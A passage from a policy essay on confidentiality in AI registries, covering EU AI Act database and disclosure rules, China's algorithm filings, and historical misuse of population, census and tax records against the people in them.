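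The non-public entries are also shorter. If Larkmoor sold a program to the police, it would file seven of the thirteen items and leave out the description of data and logic. The police force would leave out its summary of the effects on fundamental rights. If Larkmoor concluded that its police program was not high-risk, it would not have to enter the legal ground for that conclusion, though it would for a program sold to schools. Statewatch's *Annex II*, a civil-liberties group's reprint of the forms, shows which fields do not apply to police and migration systems.

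The argument for secrecy is that suspects and smugglers could use a public list to learn which tools a force has and how to avoid them. This is a serious argument for some systems, because a smuggler who knows that a border force predicts crossings from phone data can travel without a phone.

Campaigners in the ProtectNotSurveil coalition objected in 2024 that the arrangement shuts out the public, journalists and the people these systems affect, in the areas where the state has the most power over them. For many of the entries, the campaigners have the stronger argument. An asylum seeker who learns that a ministry uses software to assess applications can do little to evade it, but she needs to know it exists to challenge the result.

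The security argument also explains only why the public can't read an entry, not why supervisors get less information than they do about a hiring program. A rights summary written for publication is unlikely to contain much that would help a thief, so the rule of minimal collection that McKernon and colleagues proposed, which limits the damage from a stolen file, is a weak reason to omit it. Without the summary, a supervisor with limited staff has more difficulty deciding which systems to examine first.

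Other public bodies can obtain records indirectly. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request documents they need for their work from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI systems on the market. An equality body investigating a police program could therefore see records about it without having access to the database, but it would first have to know that the program existed.

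### Critical infrastructure and real-world tests

Systems that help run the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure go into national registers. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for users of the database tells providers of these systems to contact their national authorities. Because the registers are separate, a saboteur who breaks into one does not get a list for the whole EU. But Article 49 has only one sentence on these registers, and it leaves each country to decide what they must contain and who may read them. The more useful information the least secure register holds, the more attractive it will be to a saboteur.

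The exception covers only *high-risk* infrastructure systems. If a company decides that its program for an electricity grid is not high-risk, the text requires the company to register it in the public EU database, under an entry that names it and describes its purpose. This may not matter much if the company is right about the risk, but if it is wrong, it will have publicly listed a sensitive system.

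The database's rule on real-world tests is its closest match to Larkmoor's unfinished training run, because it covers products that are not yet on sale. A company that tests a high-risk system on real users must file an identification number for the test, the names of those involved, a description of the system, a summary of the test plan, and a note if the test stops early. The public can see this information only if the company agrees. That consent rule is sensible, because a rival could still beat the product to market, and it gives the registrant more control than any rule in New York's Act. However, Article 71 opens the entries to "market surveillance authorities", which on its face includes those of all 27 member states. It does not limit each regulator to tests in its own country, whereas the recital sets such a limit for police systems.

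### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, still requires providers to register systems they consider not high-risk. On the form, they no longer have to list the countries where the system is available or summarise why it is not high-risk. They must still state which of the AI Act's exceptions they rely on, keep their full assessment, and give it to a regulator on request.

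This saves a company perhaps an hour of work per system, but the public can now see only which exception the company claims and not its reasoning, which was the part an outsider could have disputed. After the amendment, Article 49 still requires providers of police systems to fill in one of the deleted fields, a small drafting error of the kind found in New York's Act.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It did not postpone the registration duty in Article 49, which is in a different section of the same chapter. That duty therefore falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated text. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk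 AI systems* concludes that the duty "formally remains applicable" from that day. A press article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that registration appears to have slipped to the second half of 2027, but notes the same mismatch in dates.

The later date makes more practical sense. The article that classifies these systems as high-risk does not apply to them until December 2027, so it is hard to say what a company would be failing to register before then. To register, a provider also has to upload a declaration that its system meets the Act's requirements, which do not apply yet either. A cautious company might register anyway, but a regulator would have trouble fining one that waited.

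Even after 2027 the database will fill slowly. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Many systems that police forces already use might therefore not appear for years, even in the non-public part.

There is little sign that anyone uses the database. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls it the official database and says it provides "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". In August 2026 the page carried the heading "POC", presumably for proof of concept, and showed no entries or count of entries. Even a full database would not be comprehensive, because private deployers don't have to register.

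### Article 78 on confidentiality

Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, covers information that authorities obtain while applying the Act, whether or not it came through the database. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, it binds the Commission, the market surveillance authorities, the private or public bodies that certify systems, and "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying the Act. That last phrase is useful because it covers consultants and outside experts, whom New York's clause on authorised personnel does not mention.

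Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must protect it against cyber-attack and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. If Larkmoor sent a regulator its test results for an investigation, the regulator could not keep them indefinitely in case they became useful. The Act sets no fixed retention period, though, and the regulator itself decides when it no longer needs the data. A company has no easy way to find out whether the regulator still has its data.

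A separate provision makes source code harder for a regulator to get than other records. The regulator must give reasons for its request, must need the code to check that the system complies with the Act, and must first have exhausted the tests it can do with documents and data or found them insufficient. The same order of steps would be easy to apply to other sensitive records, such as a description of how a developer protects its model weights.

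Article 78 sets weaker limits on how authorities use data they already have. It requires confidentiality but does not expressly ban using the data for another official purpose. The duty to delete does imply that the original purpose matters. The article also does not affect the authorities' other rights and duties to exchange information, or the parties' duty to provide information under national criminal law. It would therefore create no new obstacle for a prosecutor with a valid order.

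Some onward sharing is compulsory. Once a year, market surveillance authorities must tell the Commission and national competition authorities about anything they have found that "may be of potential interest" under competition law. Those that supervise certain banks should also pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank without delay. A company in Europe can therefore at least learn from the law that its competition authority may receive findings about it, whereas New York's forwarding clause lets DIGIT choose any governmental entity. But "potential interest" is a very low threshold, and a large AI developer's files could meet it most years.

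The Act adds a restriction on confidential information exchanged between authorities only in police, border, immigration and asylum cases. If disclosure would endanger public or national security, the recipient must first consult the authority that supplied the information and the agency that uses the system, but it doesn't need their consent. Such exchanges can't include sensitive operational data. Larkmoor has no right to the advance notice that a police force gets when information about its software may be disclosed, even if the information is about Larkmoor's model.

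When a police, immigration or asylum authority builds its own system, the technical documents stay on its premises. The regulator can demand immediate access, but only staff with the right security clearance may read them. This resembles the on-site inspection suggested earlier for Larkmoor's security measures. However, the European regulator may also take a copy, so the documents are not strictly confined to the premises.

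Foreign regulators can receive confidential information only if a confidentiality agreement between their country and the EU or the member state guarantees adequate protection. DIGIT could have used a similar condition for Ohio and Texas.

### A clause that limits purpose

The 2026 amendments gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now also supervises many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which would include Larkmoor's hiring program. The amendments also added Article 75a, which says that information collected under it "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation".

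That purpose is broad, since the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to support innovation, among other things. But unlike the 2024 registry proposal, the clause rules out some identifiable official uses. The AI Office could not hand Larkmoor's answers to a tax inspector, or to a lawyer building an unrelated case about customer records, as New York's Attorney General might. A recital applies the same idea to the EU's law on online platforms, so that officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

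The clause does not cover what companies enter in the database or what national regulators collect under their own powers. It may also conflict with the annual report to competition authorities. If the AI Office has to make such reports too, Larkmoor could argue that the clause forbids them, and the Office could reply that a report the Act requires is by definition a use for the Act's purpose. The clause would be stronger if it addressed this conflict.

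### The Model Documentation Form

Larkmoor's model falls under different rules from its hiring program. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which the developer fills in and keeps up to date, retaining old versions until ten years after the model's release. The developer sends the authorities items from the form only when the AI Office asks for them, and a national authority has to make its request through the AI Office.

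Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's tasks "at the time of the request". This wording rules out collecting information now for possible use later. A voluntary code can't bind the AI Office by itself, but Article 91 of the Act also requires requests to state their legal basis and purpose, as does Article 75a for AI systems. Under Article 75a, a company can decline a simple request without penalty, but it must not answer falsely. A formal decision carries fines, and the company can challenge it in the Court of Justice.

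The form also varies the detail by recipient. The AI Office can ask for the exact number of parameters, to at least two significant figures. National authorities and companies that build products on the model see only a range, and the highest range is "more than one trillion". A rival posing as a customer would learn very little from that range about a model of Larkmoor's size. The method fails if the reader can calculate the number from other fields, as was possible with Larkmoor's compute and token counts.

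Disclosure on request leaves the government with fewer copies than New York's quarterly summaries do, and it creates a written reason for each one. But officials must know what to ask for. A regulator that has never heard of a dangerous test result won't request it, and the company will seldom volunteer it. The form would therefore be a poor replacement for incident reports, and developers of the most advanced models have further duties under a separate chapter of the code. The form is better suited to facts that rarely change and that officials need only occasionally, such as a model's architecture.

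### Access logs and outside review

None of these provisions requires a log of which officials opened a database entry, or of who read a document after the AI Office received it. A request under the code or Article 75a leaves a record of what an authority wanted and why, but that record would not show whether another official later opened the answer out of curiosity.

The nearest thing to outside review is the "independent audit report" that, under the recital on the database, should be part of the procedure for setting it up. The stated aim is to ensure that the database functions fully. An auditor could check the access controls as part of that, but an audit at launch can't detect later misuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor can investigate how the Commission handles the personal data, so the people named in an entry have a better chance of outside help than the company that filed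 it.

The omission is odd because the Omnibus contains almost exactly the missing rule, but for companies. Its Article 4a lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their AI systems. They must limit re-use, document who has access, keep the data from other parties, delete it when the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why they needed it. With a few changes of wording, lawmakers could apply most of these conditions to officials who read the non-public part of the database.

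They would also need to add a penalty. The Act's article on fines covers infringements by operators, the companies and bodies that supply or use AI. An official who misused an entry would be subject to staff rules or national law.

### China's algorithm and generative AI filings

China's registry has been operating for longer than New York's or the EU's. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, a company must file its name, the type and use of the algorithm, a self-assessment, and the text it proposes to make public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for, and keeps the self-assessment.

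Rules from 2023 extended the filing system to generative AI services for the public, which also need a security assessment. The published lists identify the model and the company. The regulator receives much more, including information about training data and the measures that stop the model from producing forbidden content. Companies generally wait for their filing to be accepted before they launch, so in practice it works much like a licence.

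Both sets of rules forbid officials to disclose trade secrets and personal information or to provide them to others "illegally", so they do not prohibit any transfer that another law allows. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies seek data for an investigation.

China's Cybersecurity Law, as passed in 2016, went further than New York's Act in one respect. It allowed the authorities to use information obtained while protecting network security only for that purpose, and it provided for disciplinary action against officials who broke this rule. Whether algorithm filings count as network security is debatable, though the 2022 rules cite the law as part of their legal basis. A company would also take a risk by raising the point, because the agency it would be challenging decides whether it can launch its next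 product.

Even a strictly enforced purpose limit would do little to stop officials from using filings to tighten censorship, as many people outside China fear, because controlling what citizens read is one of the system's stated aims. Using a filing for other ends, such as passing a private firm's self-assessment to a state-owned rival, would breach the limit, but outsiders have little chance of detecting this. The 2022 rules require companies to keep network logs and assist inspectors, but do not require the regulator to log who reads the filings or to publish how other agencies use them.

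## Population registers and censuses used against the people in them

Unlike registers of people, no AI registry has yet gone through a war or a hostile change of government, so nobody knows how well the American, European and Chinese rules would work under those conditions. During the Second World War, governments in the Netherlands and the United States used facts that officials had collected for ordinary administration against a minority of residents. Historians who have searched the archives in both countries disagree about how much harm the Dutch records caused.

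### The Dutch population register

From 1850, common national rules required every Dutch municipality to keep a register of its residents. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009), a study of how far registration helped the Nazis to kill Jews, describes how municipalities moved from books to family cards and, in 1938, to one card per person. Residents had to report each change of address. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes the chief Dutch statistician's 1938 boast that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He wanted to simplify local administration and help social research, but the cards also showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation.

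Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, and by July its officials wanted a list naming all Jews there. They first planned to copy the names from the municipal registers, which would have required no help from Jews. Jacobus Lentz, the Dutch civil servant whose inspectorate supervised the registers, objected on technical grounds. The Germans wanted to count Jewish grandparents, but the register cards recorded only membership of a congregation, and tracing everyone's ancestry would take years. He also warned that the security police would soon muddle a separate register.

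The Germans dropped the plan and made Jews register themselves. Their order of 10 January 1941 applied to anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. According to EHRI's *Rijksinspectie van de Bevolkingsregisters*, an archive guide, each person had to pay one guilder for proof of registration and could go to prison for up to five years for refusing to register. Almost everyone complied, partly because they assumed the authorities could find the information anyway. Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* gives a total of 160,820 registrations, and the Nazis classed about 140,000 of these people as full Jews.

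Lentz wrote the instructions and checked the results. Of the 526 municipalities that sent in forms, he wrote to 324 about errors and omissions. He hired a punched-card machine to count the forms. Tammes read the surviving correspondence and found no municipality that had sabotaged the work. Clerks put a tab on each Jewish resident's card in the population register so they could pull it out quickly.

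Lentz also developed the identity card that everyone aged 15 or over had to have from April 1941. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and, for Jews, a large "J". Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes it as harder to forge than the cards of any other occupied European country. Lentz set up a central registry of the cards so that police could check whether one was genuine.

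By 1942 some of the addresses on the registration forms were out of date. In May and June the Germans told municipalities in most provinces to send current lists, in German and in five copies, to the office that organised the deportations. The deadline was 15 July. Trains began to leave the Westerbork transit camp for the death camps that month.

Checking the forms for accuracy may also have led to deaths. In 1941, 18,886 people whom the Nazis classed as full Jews registered as married to non-Jews, a group the Germans later exempted from deportation. Lentz's inspectorate doubted the number because many people had misunderstood the questions, and the Germans made everyone in the group declare their marriage again. By the end of November 1942, only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that thousands more might have qualified for the exemption if nobody had counted the mixed marriages. In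 AI registry terms, this check was a compliance audit, and it made the register both more accurate and more dangerous to the people in it.

Members of the Dutch resistance attacked the Amsterdam register in 1943 to destroy its records, and in April 1944 the Royal Air Force bombed the inspectorate in The Hague, destroying most of the original forms. By then the Germans had already killed most of their Jewish victims from the Netherlands. They also had other copies, because typists from the Jewish Council had copied the forms into two card catalogues, one for the deportation office.

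After the war the Dutch government told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" for destruction, but many town halls had kept copies of their wartime lists. Historians later used those copies to calculate how many people had survived.

### Whether the register caused the high death rate

About 73 percent of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Seltzer and Anderson argue that the register and the identity cards played an important part in the higher Dutch death rate. They point out that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering.

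In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, Croes (2006) disputes the register's importance. He and Tammes compared wartime lists with a memorial book of the dead for 126,619 people in 306 municipalities. The survival rate was 25 percent in Amsterdam, 46 percent in the city of Utrecht, 52 percent in Enschede and 12 percent in Winschoten. Every municipality had registered its Jews in the same way, so Croes concludes that registration can't explain these differences and that being on the lists did not make people's deaths inevitable. Nationally, he and Tammes also found no difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews.

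The local figures are inexact because a computer matched people by their date of birth and the first two letters of their names, so one typing error could cause a dead person to be counted as a survivor. Croes estimates that such errors raised the calculated average survival rate by 2.5 percentage points. The error may be larger in some places. The University of Groningen's *Meer Joden in vijf Groningse gemeenten vermoord dan tot nu toe bekend* (2023) reports that a third fewer Jews survived in five municipalities than an earlier estimate of 15 percent implied. But errors of this size could not explain the gap between Winschoten and Enschede.

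The comparison between municipalities is weaker evidence than Croes and Tammes suggest, because good registers in every municipality could have raised the death rate everywhere without causing differences between municipalities. Croes and Tammes also took their names from the registration lists, so their data omit anyone who avoided registering. Their finding about German Jews therefore doesn't refute Seltzer and Anderson's argument about refugees. However, Croes and Tammes report that very few people avoided registration, which makes that argument doubtful anyway.

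Tammes also compared 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. He sorted them into those that registered Jews before deporting or killing them, those that registered them late or only in part, and those that did not register them. With each step towards less registration, the death rate rose by 10.6 percentage points on average, though the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.196). In Lithuania, Ukraine and Poland, where he counts no general registration, more than 90 percent of Jews died. Special killing units shot many of them near their homes, and local police and residents pointed them out, so the killers did not need a list. The comparison shows that the Nazis could kill without a register, but it is much less informative about places where they summoned people by post.

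Belgium is a better comparison. Its municipalities also registered Jews, and Antwerp took on forty extra staff to keep the register up to date. Yet a far smaller share of Belgian Jews died. Within Belgium, the rate was 65 percent in Antwerp and 37 percent in Brussels. Denmark had no registration, and the Jewish community moved its own files into public archives before German soldiers raided its offices. More than 90 percent of Danish Jews survived, but they also had an early warning and boats to neutral Sweden.

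Other explanations fit the difference between countries at least as well. One is the form of occupation, an argument by the historian Hans Blom that Croes summarises. Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian administration in which the SS and the Nazi Party were strong, while military administrations ran Belgium and much of France and were slower to carry out the persecution. The Vichy government in France also resisted the deportation of Jews born there. The form of occupation probably explains a good deal, but like the register, it can't explain why Enschede and Winschoten differed, because it was the same throughout the Netherlands.

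Croes links those local differences to the hunt for people in hiding. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German. The police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, although about the same number had hidden in each country. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis caught about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding, for a bounty that rose from 7.5 to 40 guilders per person, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014). The same article describes an escape route through the caves of Limburg, a southern province where almost half of the Jews survived.

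Even Tammes, whose statistics show no effect, writes that the high Dutch death rate seems partly due to registration. Most victims received a summons at the address on their card, or police went to that address and took them away. Tammes's view seems the most reasonable. The Nazis did not need a register to commit genocide, and nobody can say how many Dutch deaths the register caused, but officials used it at several known steps and it saved them work at each one. The people who design a register can change the register, but not who might one day occupy their country.

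### The American census of 1940

American officials had shared census records long before the Second World War. During the First World War, the Census Bureau released details of several hundred young men to courts, draft boards and the Justice Department, and in 1921 its director let a private literacy campaign use the census to find people who could not read. A 1929 law restricted the bureau's use of people's answers to statistical purposes.

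The 1940 US census included a question about race. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau published the first of several special reports on Japanese Americans. In January 1942 it told the military how many Japanese Americans lived in each census tract, roughly a neighbourhood. The next month it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help remove Japanese Americans to inland camps. It also supplied maps showing how many of them lived on each block. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the block-level data covered neighbourhoods in seven states.

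The maps contained no names, but soldiers who know that a block has twelve Japanese American residents can find them by knocking on doors. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", statistics for areas so small that people can use them to plan operations on the ground.

Officials released the names of individuals separately. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which set aside the census's promise of confidentiality and let the Secretary of Commerce share individual records for use in the war. The Census Bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Seltzer and Anderson found that the bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had been willing to ignore the confidentiality law even before Congress received the bill.

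In August 1943 the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for a list of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports that the list had 76 people on it and that the Treasury Secretary said it was needed to protect the President. The list included addresses, ages, citizenship and occupations, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. Fordham University, where one of the researchers worked, says the bureau supplied it in only seven days. That speed suggests that officials already had a routine for such requests.

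| Release | Date | What it contained | Was it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special reports | From December 1941 | Published statistics on Japanese Americans | Yes |
| Tract counts | January 1942 | Number of Japanese Americans in each tract | Probably, under the 1929 law |
| Block maps | 1942 | Number of Japanese Americans on each block | Probably |
| Washington list | August 1943 | Names, addresses and personal details of 76 people | Yes, under the 1942 Act |

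The names therefore had a clearer legal basis than the neighbourhood counts. The Honolulu Advertiser states that the 1942 statistics were also legal under the Second War Powers Act, but the bureau handed over the tract counts two months before Congress passed it. The best defence of those counts is that the 1929 law allowed statistical uses. Seltzer and Anderson reply that releasing such detailed figures broke the spirit of the promise, if not the letter. The law restricted the bureau to producing statistics but did little to limit what the army could do with them. A registry law that allows "statistical" or "aggregate" disclosures could leave the same gap.

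The bureau's counts also did far more harm than the names it disclosed. The counts helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the whole West Coast. The only list of names that researchers have confirmed dates from more than a year later and covered 76 people on the other side of the country. It does not show that the bureau supplied names for the removal itself.

The public learned about the list only in 2007. History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data* recounts that the bureau had apologised in 2000 for sharing aggregate data, but had denied releasing names and had no record of doing so. Anderson and Seltzer found the evidence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled requests from other agencies. They also found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI. None of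 these concerned Japanese Americans, so officials had begun to use the emergency power for other cases.

The power expired in 1947. Anderson writes that Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual records in 1976.

### Arab ancestry in the 2000s

The Census Bureau later gave homeland security officials tabulations of people of Arab ancestry. These were again counts, unlike the tax and health records with names attached that agencies have since passed to immigration authorities for deportations. No mass removal followed, but the tabulations alarmed many Arab Americans, and the bureau tightened its rules on such requests. Anderson and Seltzer (2006) compared the episode with the treatment of Japanese Americans after Pearl Harbor and looked for ethical principles that would cover both.

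Tighter rules inside an agency are useful because someone senior can ask why a police or security body wants figures on one small group. But they are easy to undo, since the agency can relax them without asking Congress. When the 1943 list came to light, Arab American, Japanese American and civil liberties groups jointly urged Congress to investigate and make sure nothing similar was happening, according to the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee (ADC).

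### What carries over to a registry of companies

Any register can be misused after a change of government. In Rwanda, Belgian colonial officials used a population register in the 1930s to fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi, as part of a policy that favoured Tutsis. Seltzer and Anderson describe how the same system, still running in 1994, helped the organisers of the genocide plan killings of Tutsis, a use the colonial officials could hardly have foreseen.

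A hostile government would need a registry much less to find AI companies than to find people. Larkmoor, for instance, could presumably be found through its website or its heavy electricity use. But the registry would give the government details such as test results, security measures and the names of staff.

Leaving the most sensitive details off the form helps, but a government can demand them later. The Germans lacked the ancestry data they wanted in the Netherlands, so they ordered people to supply it. In Athens, the retreating Italians destroyed their lists of Jews and the rabbi refused to provide a new one, so the Germans told Jews to register at the synagogue. In New York, DIGIT could add the missing fields to its form. But having to ask for the data delays a government and reveals its interest, and the Danish case shows how valuable a warning can be.

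The risk from emergency laws applies almost unchanged to AI registries. Anderson and Seltzer discuss the 1942 Act in a history of confidentiality for business data, because the promise that Congress set aside had protected companies' answers as well as households'. In a war, the army would probably want Larkmoor's compute figures and test results more than most of what companies told the census in 1940. New York's legislature could repeal its confidentiality clauses in a day, and Congress might override them. Even with good lawyers, Larkmoor would struggle to enforce a promise that the legislature had lawfully withdrawn.

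Aggregates are even less safe in a registry of companies than in a census. Census totals exposed groups of people when they covered small areas, but a registry includes so few companies that even a total for the whole of New York could expose one of them. DIGIT's annual report will give only anonymised totals. Suppose Larkmoor and two rivals are the only companies to report incidents, and the total is nine. If Larkmoor reported four, it knows its rivals reported five between them. If one rival has publicly admitted to two, Larkmoor can work out that the other reported three.

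Officials at an AI registry are as likely as any others to volunteer their help. Seltzer and Anderson concluded from the twentieth-century cases they studied that career ambition and professional zeal mattered more than ideology, patriotism or fear, though they warn that these cases may not be typical. Lentz was an expert in population registers who kept improving his own. An official proud of a new database of training runs might offer it to the defence ministry before anyone asked. A clause on permitted uses would do little to stop an official who believed that this was one of them. Keeping a record of each disclosure outside the office that made it would at least let others find out. Without the Commerce Department's copies, Anderson and Seltzer might never have proved that the Census Bureau released the names.

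The worst harms in these cases do not apply to companies. A government can seize or ruin a company, but it cannot deport one. There are also only a few large AI developers, and they have money, lawyers and access to journalists. By contrast, a critic of the census releases told the Los Angeles Times that governments have tended to use such data against people of colour who lacked the means to defend themselves.

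Some AI company employees may face a similar risk. If a registry listed the name and nationality of everyone with access to a model's weights, a government at war could use it to identify employees born in an enemy country. A security official could give a respectable reason for requesting nationalities, since spies do recruit people through family ties abroad. But the company can keep that list, like the description of its security measures, instead of submitting it to the registry.

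## Tax, health and school records passed to immigration authorities

Congress set aside the American census promise during a war. Since then, governments have also sought ordinary administrative records for immigration enforcement in peacetime, while the written limits on those records were still in force. The American tax code is the best test of such limits because it has nearly everything that New York's AI law lacks. Among other protections, it restricts who can receive records, requires written reasons and sets prison terms for officials who break the rules. Even so, in August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration authorities 47,289 home addresses in a way that a federal judge later held unlawful.

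### How section 6103 protects a tax return

Until 1976 the executive branch decided who could see tax returns, and President Nixon's White House tried to harass people on its "enemies list". Congress then rewrote section 6103 of the tax code to control when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may disclose tax information. *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, explains how the section works.

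Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, makes tax information confidential "except as authorized by this title". That title is the tax code itself, so a general power in another law does not authorize disclosure.

The section then lists exceptions, including those for terrorism, court proceedings and fugitives, and agencies can't add to the list. In ordinary criminal investigations outside tax, investigators need an order from a federal judge to get information that a taxpayer filed. They need only a letter to get facts that the IRS learned from someone else, such as a bank's report of interest paid.

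That letter must come from the head of the agency or its inspector general, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). It must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under which the agency is investigating, and the "specific reason or reasons" why the information is relevant. The IRS may then disclose the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in that case, who may use it only for that case.

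The receiving agency must also keep a permanent record of each request, with the reason and date, store the information securely, limit which staff can see it, and return or destroy it after use. The IRS inspects recipients and can stop sharing information with any that don't meet these requirements.

An official who wilfully discloses tax information commits a felony and can go to prison for up to five years. The Internal Revenue Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* extends the ban to contractors and former employees. Looking up a return out of curiosity is a separate crime. The taxpayer can also sue the government for at least $1,000 per unlawful disclosure, though not if the official misread section 6103 in good faith.

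If New York had copied these rules, DIGIT could forward Larkmoor's risk summary only to investigators working on a particular case, and an investigator who leaked it could go to prison.

Section 6103 gives addresses, the item an immigration officer most wants, less protection than other information that taxpayers supply. Under the rule on letters, a taxpayer's name, address and tax number count as information that the taxpayer did not supply, although the taxpayer usually did. For years the IRS made up for this by interpretation. Its staff manual called requests for addresses alone invalid, because the requester must already have an address to put in the letter. A 1999 IRS memorandum took the position that Congress would have to change section 6103 before the immigration service could have tax information. However, the manual does not have the force of law, and a later administration can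 interpret the same statute differently.

### Three requests in 2025

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people, first wrote to the IRS in February 2025. It asked for the addresses, social security numbers, relatives and internet details of about 700,000 people with deportation orders. IRS lawyers refused the request because it did not meet the legal conditions.

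On 7 April the IRS and ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), signed an agreement on how ICE should request addresses. The agreement repeated the conditions in section 6103 almost one by one, and the IRS agreed to return any request that did not meet them. Several IRS officials, including acting commissioner Melanie Krause, quit over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

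ICE's next request, in June, covered its "full alien population" of more than 7 million people. When the IRS asked for the missing details, an ICE official replied that the main goal was "to enrich" the agency's data. The IRS refused again because the head of ICE had not signed a request, the reasons were not specific, and ICE had neither properly identified its investigators nor promised to use the data only for those investigators' cases.

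Within a week ICE tried a third time, with a list of about 1.28 million people. The lawyer who had overseen the second refusal told staff to send nothing until he approved. Then a Treasury official phoned to tell the staff to get approval from a different lawyer, who gave it the same day. The IRS sent the addresses on 7 August. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reconstructed these events from internal emails it had ordered the government to produce.

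The two refusals show that detailed conditions help honest officials. A lawyer who merely thinks a request is a bad idea can easily be overruled, but one who can point to a missing signature and three other defects is harder to overrule. Section 6103 doesn't specify which lawyer has to agree, so the Treasury could pick another. A registry law could give the decision to one named post and require anyone who overrides it to report the override in writing to an outside body. The Treasury might still have gone ahead under such a rule.

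### How the IRS applied the conditions

| Condition in section 6103 | What ICE supplied | What the IRS did |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer's name and address | A data file with a field for the address | For most people, matched only the name and tax number |
| Tax period | None | Searched from January 2022 onwards |
| Law under investigation | The crime of staying more than 90 days after a final removal order | Accepted it |
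| Specific reason | The address was "potentially at issue" in investigating that crime | Accepted it |
| Officials engaged in the case | One employee for all 1.28 million people | Sent that employee the addresses |

The IRS's computers checked each address by looking for a five- or nine-digit number where the postcode should be. Any digits would do, as the appeals court complained in a passage quoted in Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*. A person whose address ICE gave as "Unknown Address" could therefore pass.

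The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) gives two figures for the errors. The IRS matched 42,695 of the 47,289 people by tax number without comparing addresses, and the judge counted all of these as errors because the IRS had to confirm that the address was the taxpayer's. The government admitted a smaller problem, which the IRS later estimated had affected less than 5 percent of the 47,289, or fewer than about 2,400 people, whose addresses from ICE were potentially incomplete or insufficient.

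ICE gave a circular reason, saying in effect that it needed addresses for an investigation because addresses might matter to the investigation. The single employee would need more than ten years to spend one minute on each of 1.28 million cases, working eight hours a day and five days a week. The government argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data", and that ICE was responsible for the truth of what it wrote. The first argument has some merit, since many investigations do start with a list. But on that reading, almost any analyst would meet the condition.

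The plaintiffs in a parallel case, *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent* (2026), allege that ICE later opened the addresses to staff who were not working on the investigations. If so, the onward sharing that the statute was meant to prevent began inside ICE, when the addresses passed beyond the one person named on the request.

The judge held that the statute requires some individual review, though she did not object to the use of computers itself. A computer can confirm that a request names a tax year, but a person has to decide whether the reason given is specific. The same applies to any registry portal that requires officials to enter the purpose of a search. If the software accepts whatever they type, it will record a purpose for every search, even when the entry gives no real reason.

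### The court rulings

Two sets of plaintiffs challenged the arrangement in Washington, with results that appear to conflict. In the first case, immigrant groups challenged the April agreement itself. They lost in May 2025 and again on appeal on 24 February 2026. Judge Edwards held that section 6103 plainly lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a valid request, regardless of what the old manual said, and that the agreement was a policy statement with no legal force of its own. He declined to rule on what the agencies had done since signing it.

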